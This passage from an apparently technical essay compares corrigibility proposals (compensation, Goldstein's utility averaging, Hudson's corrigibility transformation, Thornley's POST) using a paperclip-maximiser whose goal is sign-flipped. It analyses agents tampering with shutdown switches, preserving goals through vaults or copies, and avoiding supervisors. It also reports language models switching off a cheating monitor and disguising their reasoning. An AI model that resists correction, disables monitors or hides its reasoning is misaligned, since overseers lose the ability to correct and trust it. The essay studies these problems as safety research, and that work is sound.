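*Learning values versus indifference* explains these mixed motives with a graph of the agent's expected score against its probability that one of two utility functions is correct. Free information can't make an agent worse off, so the curve between any two points never rises above the straight line joining them. This gives the agent a reason to learn. But the ends of the curve usually differ in height, which gives the agent a reason to influence what it learns. In the ten-day example, the curve is at 360 when the agent is certain of u and at 0 when it is certain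 of −u.

The post suggests using compensation to level the two ends, which would remove the bias and keep the desire to learn, but Armstrong reports that he couldn't get this to work. A sign flip shows one difficulty. On day 1, the designers could level the ends by writing the second function as 360 − u. An agent with even odds would then gain 180 points by learning the sign for free and wouldn't care which sign it was. But if a fire destroyed the factory at the end of day 4, the agent could make at most 120 clips. The ends would then be 120 and 360, and the agent would hope to learn that clips are bad. A commenter's proposal to rescale each function so that its best attainable value is 1 has the same difficulty unless the designers rescale again whenever the agent's prospects change.

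### Giving the later self a share of the decision

The philosopher Simon Goldstein proposes changing how the agent makes decisions while leaving its goals alone. He borrows a theory the philosopher Richard Pettigrew developed for people facing choices that will change what they want. The agent rates each outcome by a weighted average of its present utility function and the one it would have in that outcome.

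In Goldstein's example, an agent has made 500 paperclips and values each at 1. If it keeps its goal, it will make 500 more. If it switches, it will make 500 staples and value each at 10. Keeping the goal is worth 1,000 by its present utility function, and switching is worth 500. If the agent instead gives equal weight to its present function and the one it will have after the choice, keeping the goal is still worth 1,000, but switching is worth (500 + 5,000)/2 = 2,750, so the agent lets people change its goal.

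Goldstein says that the agent must trust the researchers to install the function they promise, and that the new function must be "sweeter", meaning that similar work earns more utility. Here the agent accepts mainly because of the sweetening. If it valued each staple at 1, switching would be worth only 500 and it would refuse. It accepts only if each staple is worth more than 3.

Goldstein doesn't consider a sign flip, so what follows is an extension of his proposal. Let w be the weight on the agent's present function and 1 − w the weight on its later one. If the flip happens, the average is

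wu + (1 − w)(−u) = (2w − 1)u

The agent wants clips to survive the flip if w is above one half, and wants none to survive if w is below one half. At exactly one half, the utilities cancel, so every outcome of a flip is worth 0.

If the flip never happens, the present and later functions are both u, and clips count in full. An agent with w of at least one half can therefore expect 40(2w − 1) by sealing its vault and 300q by trying to disable the switch. It prefers to tamper if

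q > (2/15)(2w − 1)

When all the weight is on the present utility function (w = 1), the threshold chance of success for tampering with the switch is 0.13, as before. It falls to 0.07 at w = 0.75, and at w = 0.5 any chance of success is enough. Giving the later function more weight makes the agent more willing to tamper because it lowers the value of the vault without lowering the value of staying a maximiser.

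Multiplying the new function by a larger number, as in the staples example, doesn't make the agent more willing to accept the flip. An agent with the function −10u still scores at most 0, and with equal weights each clip that survives the flip would be worth −4.5, so the agent would avoid making any. The designers have to add a constant instead. If the new function is K − u and the weights are equal, the flip is worth K/2 however many clips exist. The agent is indifferent to the flip when K is 720, because K/2 then equals the 360 clips it could make as a maximiser. Like any fixed bonus, this constant becomes too low or too high when the number of clips the agent could make changes.

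Goldstein recognises that a sweeter function gives the agent a reason to manipulate people into installing it. One of his remedies is to put less weight on functions that depart further from the present one. In his example, a weight of about 0.89 on the present function makes the agent indifferent. For a flip to 3,600 − u, the same reasoning gives a weight of 0.9, assuming no clips survive. But at that weight, each surviving clip is worth 0.8. If the agent seals 40 clips so that they survive, it can expect 0.8 × 40 + 360 = 392 from the flip, so it prepares for the flip and prefers it to staying as it is. Only equal weights remove the reason to prepare, and the agent is then indifferent only if the constant is exactly twice what it could achieve by staying as it is.

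His other remedy is to use the average only for acts that take little effort and to judge all others by the present function. This discourages an agent from working hard to get a function that gives higher scores. It doesn't discourage sabotage, because sabotage scores well under the present function.

A second flip would need more sweetening. An agent with the function 720 − u and no clips left scores 720 by staying a minimiser, so with equal weights it will accept a switch back to maximising u only if the operators offer at least u + 720. If that agent could then make 180 clips, the operators would have to offer at least 1,080 − u to flip it a third time. Goldstein suggests starting agents with fairly dull functions to leave room for sweeter ones, but each correction would use up some of that room.

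He also argues that his approach is more general than indifference, which he says has to be adjusted for each new goal. That fairly describes the shutdown model by Soares and colleagues, but Armstrong's rule for value change already covers any two utility functions, as long as the agent can only achieve finite amounts of utility.

### Letting the agent refuse

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Rubi Hudson gives the agent an easy way to refuse an update and rewards it for not refusing. This is the opposite of trying to make the update impossible to refuse.

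The construction starts from any reward function and discount factor, which together make up the agent's original goal.

1. Every action now includes a choice between refusing and accepting any update that arrives during that step. Refusing costs nothing.
2. For each action a, the agent predicts the total discounted reward it would earn under its original goal if it took a and refused updates. Call this Q(a, refuse).
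3. Its new reward for taking a is Q(a, refuse), whether or not it actually refuses, plus a small bonus δ if it accepts.
4. The agent cares only about the reward for the present step, and it receives that reward after choosing the action but before carrying it out.

*Corrigibility Transformation* illustrates this with an agent that must cross a tile where it may receive a shutdown request. It could first detour to a button that disables such requests, but the detour takes time, and an agent that can refuse requests without penalty gains nothing by disabling them. The direct route therefore has the highest Q. The bonus then makes accepting a request better than refusing it on that route. The agent gets the bonus for being willing to accept, even if no request comes, so it has no reason to provoke one.

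Hudson proves that an agent with the transformed goal accepts updates and loses no performance before one arrives. The proof assumes that the original goal assigns no intrinsic value to which goal the agent has. The performance result also assumes that the agent's goal doesn't change the effects of its actions, except their effects on the goal itself. If the agent could block updates by some other means without giving anything up, the transformation would give it no reason not to.

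### The transformed agent before a flip

Applying the construction to the ten-day example (again, an extension of the paper) gives the following undiscounted rewards for plans up to the end of day 5.

| Plan | Clips on day 10 if the agent refuses the flip | Reward if it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Build the factory and make 60 loose clips | 360 | 360 + δ |
| Tamper with the switch, then build the factory | 300 | 300 + δ |
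| Make 40 clips and seal them in the vault | 100 | 100 + δ |

The transformed agent builds the factory, leaves its clips unsecured and accepts the flip. A compensated agent does the same, because both designs rank plans by what a maximiser would achieve if its utility function never changed. The transformed agent also treats a switch to −u the same as a switch to 1,000 − u, because its reward doesn't include the new function.

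The two designs share several faults. The transformed agent also leaves out an off switch when including one would mean making one fewer clip. It accepts bets that it won't be changed, because it calculates their value as if it were going to refuse the update.

Unlike the compensated agent, it can't gain by inflating its estimates. Each reward depends on its beliefs when it chooses an action, so any change the action makes to those beliefs comes too late to affect the reward.

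The drawback is that the operators must be prepared to accept a refusal, and the agent must believe that they are. If they would respond to a refusal by cutting the power, refusing would carry a penalty, and the agent would fortify its factory before accepting the flip, as the compensated agent does.

If the operators replace the agent's goal with plain −u, they get an ordinary minimiser that resists being changed back. For the agent to accept a second flip, they have to install the transformed version of −u, with its own option to refuse and its own bonus.

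Copies pose a similar problem. If a copy with the plain goal u would add even one clip to the total, the agent would make the copy, which would keep producing clips after the flip. Hudson proposes an extension in which an agent can also refuse updates on behalf of every agent it creates, and is penalised for creating any that don't accept updates. The extension relies on a list of the actions that create such agents, and Hudson acknowledges that nobody has yet defined exactly when one agent creates another.

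### What the experiments tested

Hudson trained small neural networks in two grid worlds. In the first, a tile on the way to the target triggered a shutdown request with a probability of 90%, and the agent could disable the tile by pushing a button. Across 64 training runs, agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89% of runs, close to the 90% that the tile allowed. Standard agents accepted it in 6%, and agents that got a large reward for shutting down accepted it in 9%. Agents that couldn't refuse a request learned to avoid it by pushing the button, which they did in 62.5% of runs.

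The second grid world includes a partial sign flip. The agent earns 1 point for every fruit it picks, ripe or unripe. If it picks an unripe fruit that somebody is supervising, it will probably receive an update to a policy trained with +1 for ripe fruit and −1 for unripe fruit. The table shows how often each type of agent accepted the update.

| Agent | 20% of tiles hold fruit | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
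| Standard | 5.1% | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| Unable to refuse | 64.5% | 47.9% | 30.0% |
| Large reward for accepting | 74.4% | 88.0% | 96.4% |
| Transformed goal | 95.0% | 98.2% | 97.7% |

The agent that couldn't refuse is the most informative comparison. Where fruit was plentiful, it picked about five unsupervised unripe fruits for every 0.3 supervised ones. It had learned to avoid correction by avoiding the supervisor, much as the agent in Holtman's factory lobbied and the realistic agent walked around the user.

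The fruit experiment only partly tests a sign flip. Ripe fruit remains good after the update, so the old and new goals still agree on half of what the agent does. The new policy also can't put an unripe fruit back on the tree, so the agent has nothing to protect before the update and no use for a vault.

Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by changing only their instructions. The models got 64 programming problems with tests that no honest solution could pass, and a monitor watched for cheating. When they had the option to switch the monitor off, Kimi-K2.5 did so in 87.5% of cases, GLM-5-Turbo in all of them, and GPT-OSS-120B in 32.8%. Hudson then told the models to think and write as though they would disable the monitor, but not to disable it. The rates fell to 3.1% for Kimi-K2.5 and zero for the other two. The share of cheating cases in which Kimi-K2.5 tried to disguise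 its reasoning also fell, from 46.6% to 0.2%.

The drop in disguised reasoning is stronger evidence than the drop in switching off the monitor, because the new instructions explicitly forbade switching off the monitor but didn't mention disguise. Neither result shows how a model would respond to a proposal to change its goal, because nobody made such a proposal.

### Agents that compare only lives of equal length

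Elliott Thornley's 2025 proposal takes another approach to shutdown. It is called POST, short for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is a possible life of the agent from start to shutdown. According to the summary in *Corrigibility Transformation*, the agent compares two trajectories only if they have the same length, so it won't give anything up to extend its own life.

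A sign flip doesn't change how long the agent runs, which is ten days in the ten-day example, so the agent compares the futures with and without the flip in the usual way and prefers the one with more clips. It therefore has the same reasons to tamper with the switch as an agent without the restriction.

Operators could instead shut the maximiser down on day 5 and start a separate minimiser. The first agent would then not give anything up to avoid the shutdown. But if it cared about the clips that exist on day 10, it would still prefer a five-day life in which it sealed its vault to one in which it did not. Hudson also objects that Thornley's agent acts as if it will certainly survive a shutdown command, even when the chance of surviving is tiny.

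### The proposals compared

| Design | Does it resist or seek a flip it foresees? | What does it do before the flip? | Does it accept a second flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced utility, nothing added | Resists | Seals clips or tampers with the switch | No |
| Sign-uncertain utility | Neither, if it can't affect the event | Leaves clips loose and keeps the means of observation working | Only if the original function provides for it |
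| Compensation | Neither | Leaves clips loose, omits off switches, takes bad bets | Yes |
| Value learning under Armstrong's condition | Can't foresee a flip and still be a maximiser | Makes no clips if it knows the flip is coming | Only if it still has some doubt |
| Averaging with equal weights, new function −u | Resists at any chance of success | Tampers with the switch | Only if the new function is sweet enough |
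| Averaging with equal weights, new function 720 − u | Neither, until its prospects change | Plans only for the chance that the flip fails | Only if the new function is at least as sweet |
| Corrigibility transformation | Neither, if it can refuse for free | Leaves clips loose, omits off switches, takes bad bets | Yes, if the operators transform the new goal too |
| Comparing only lives of equal length | Resists | Seals clips or tampers with the switch | No |

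Compensation and the corrigibility transformation are best at preventing resistance because they make the agent plan as if it would never change. For the same reason, neither agent maintains the equipment that its later self and its operators will need. Armstrong accepts that the compensated agent would sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now, and says that indifference requires this. Two other designs in the table can give a maximiser a motive to maintain the means of changing it. A sign-uncertain utility does so only for a change that its designers wrote in from the start. A value learner has some reason to protect the process it learns from while it is uncertain which function is correct, but it would stop making clips as soon as it knew that a flip was coming.

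### What the test can miss

Most corrections leave much of the old goal in place. Suppose the operators decide at the end of day 5 that 300 clips are enough, and change the agent's goal to making 300 and then stopping. A realistic agent with no compensation would have no reason to tamper with this change. It can make 300 clips by the end of day 9 if it accepts the new goal, and it can't make more than 300 if it spends a day tampering with the switch. A design that fails badly on a sign flip might therefore cause no trouble under the corrections its operators actually make.

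A design that passes the sign-flip test can also fail when the change in goals is milder. The maximiser and the minimiser can't make a deal, so designers can't learn from the test whether an agent would bargain with its later self against its operators, as the agent that was going to become a staple maker did with its box of wire. To test for such bargains, designers need a second goal that partly agrees with the first.

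Uncertainty about the change can also hide resistance. Given a choice between the factory and the vault, a realistic agent that is only 80% sure of the flip builds the factory, just as a compensated agent would. Telling the agent that the flip is certain removes this ambiguity, but real operators seldom know in advance when they will find a mistake or what the corrected goal will be. An agent that expects some correction but can't predict its content has little reason to build a vault, and more reason to gather money or keep control of how corrections reach it.

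The sign flip is an extreme case of value change that is easy to calculate, but it isn't the standard test case. Armstrong's 2016 post uses it directly, but his 2015 paper works with cake, death and two arbitrary functions. Goldstein switches from paperclips to staples. Soares et al. and Thornley study shutdown, and Hudson tests both shutdown and a flip that affects only unripe fruit. The sign flip is most useful for checking whether a design gives the agent a motive to protect its old goal. A proposal that passes still needs testing on changes where the old and new goals overlap.
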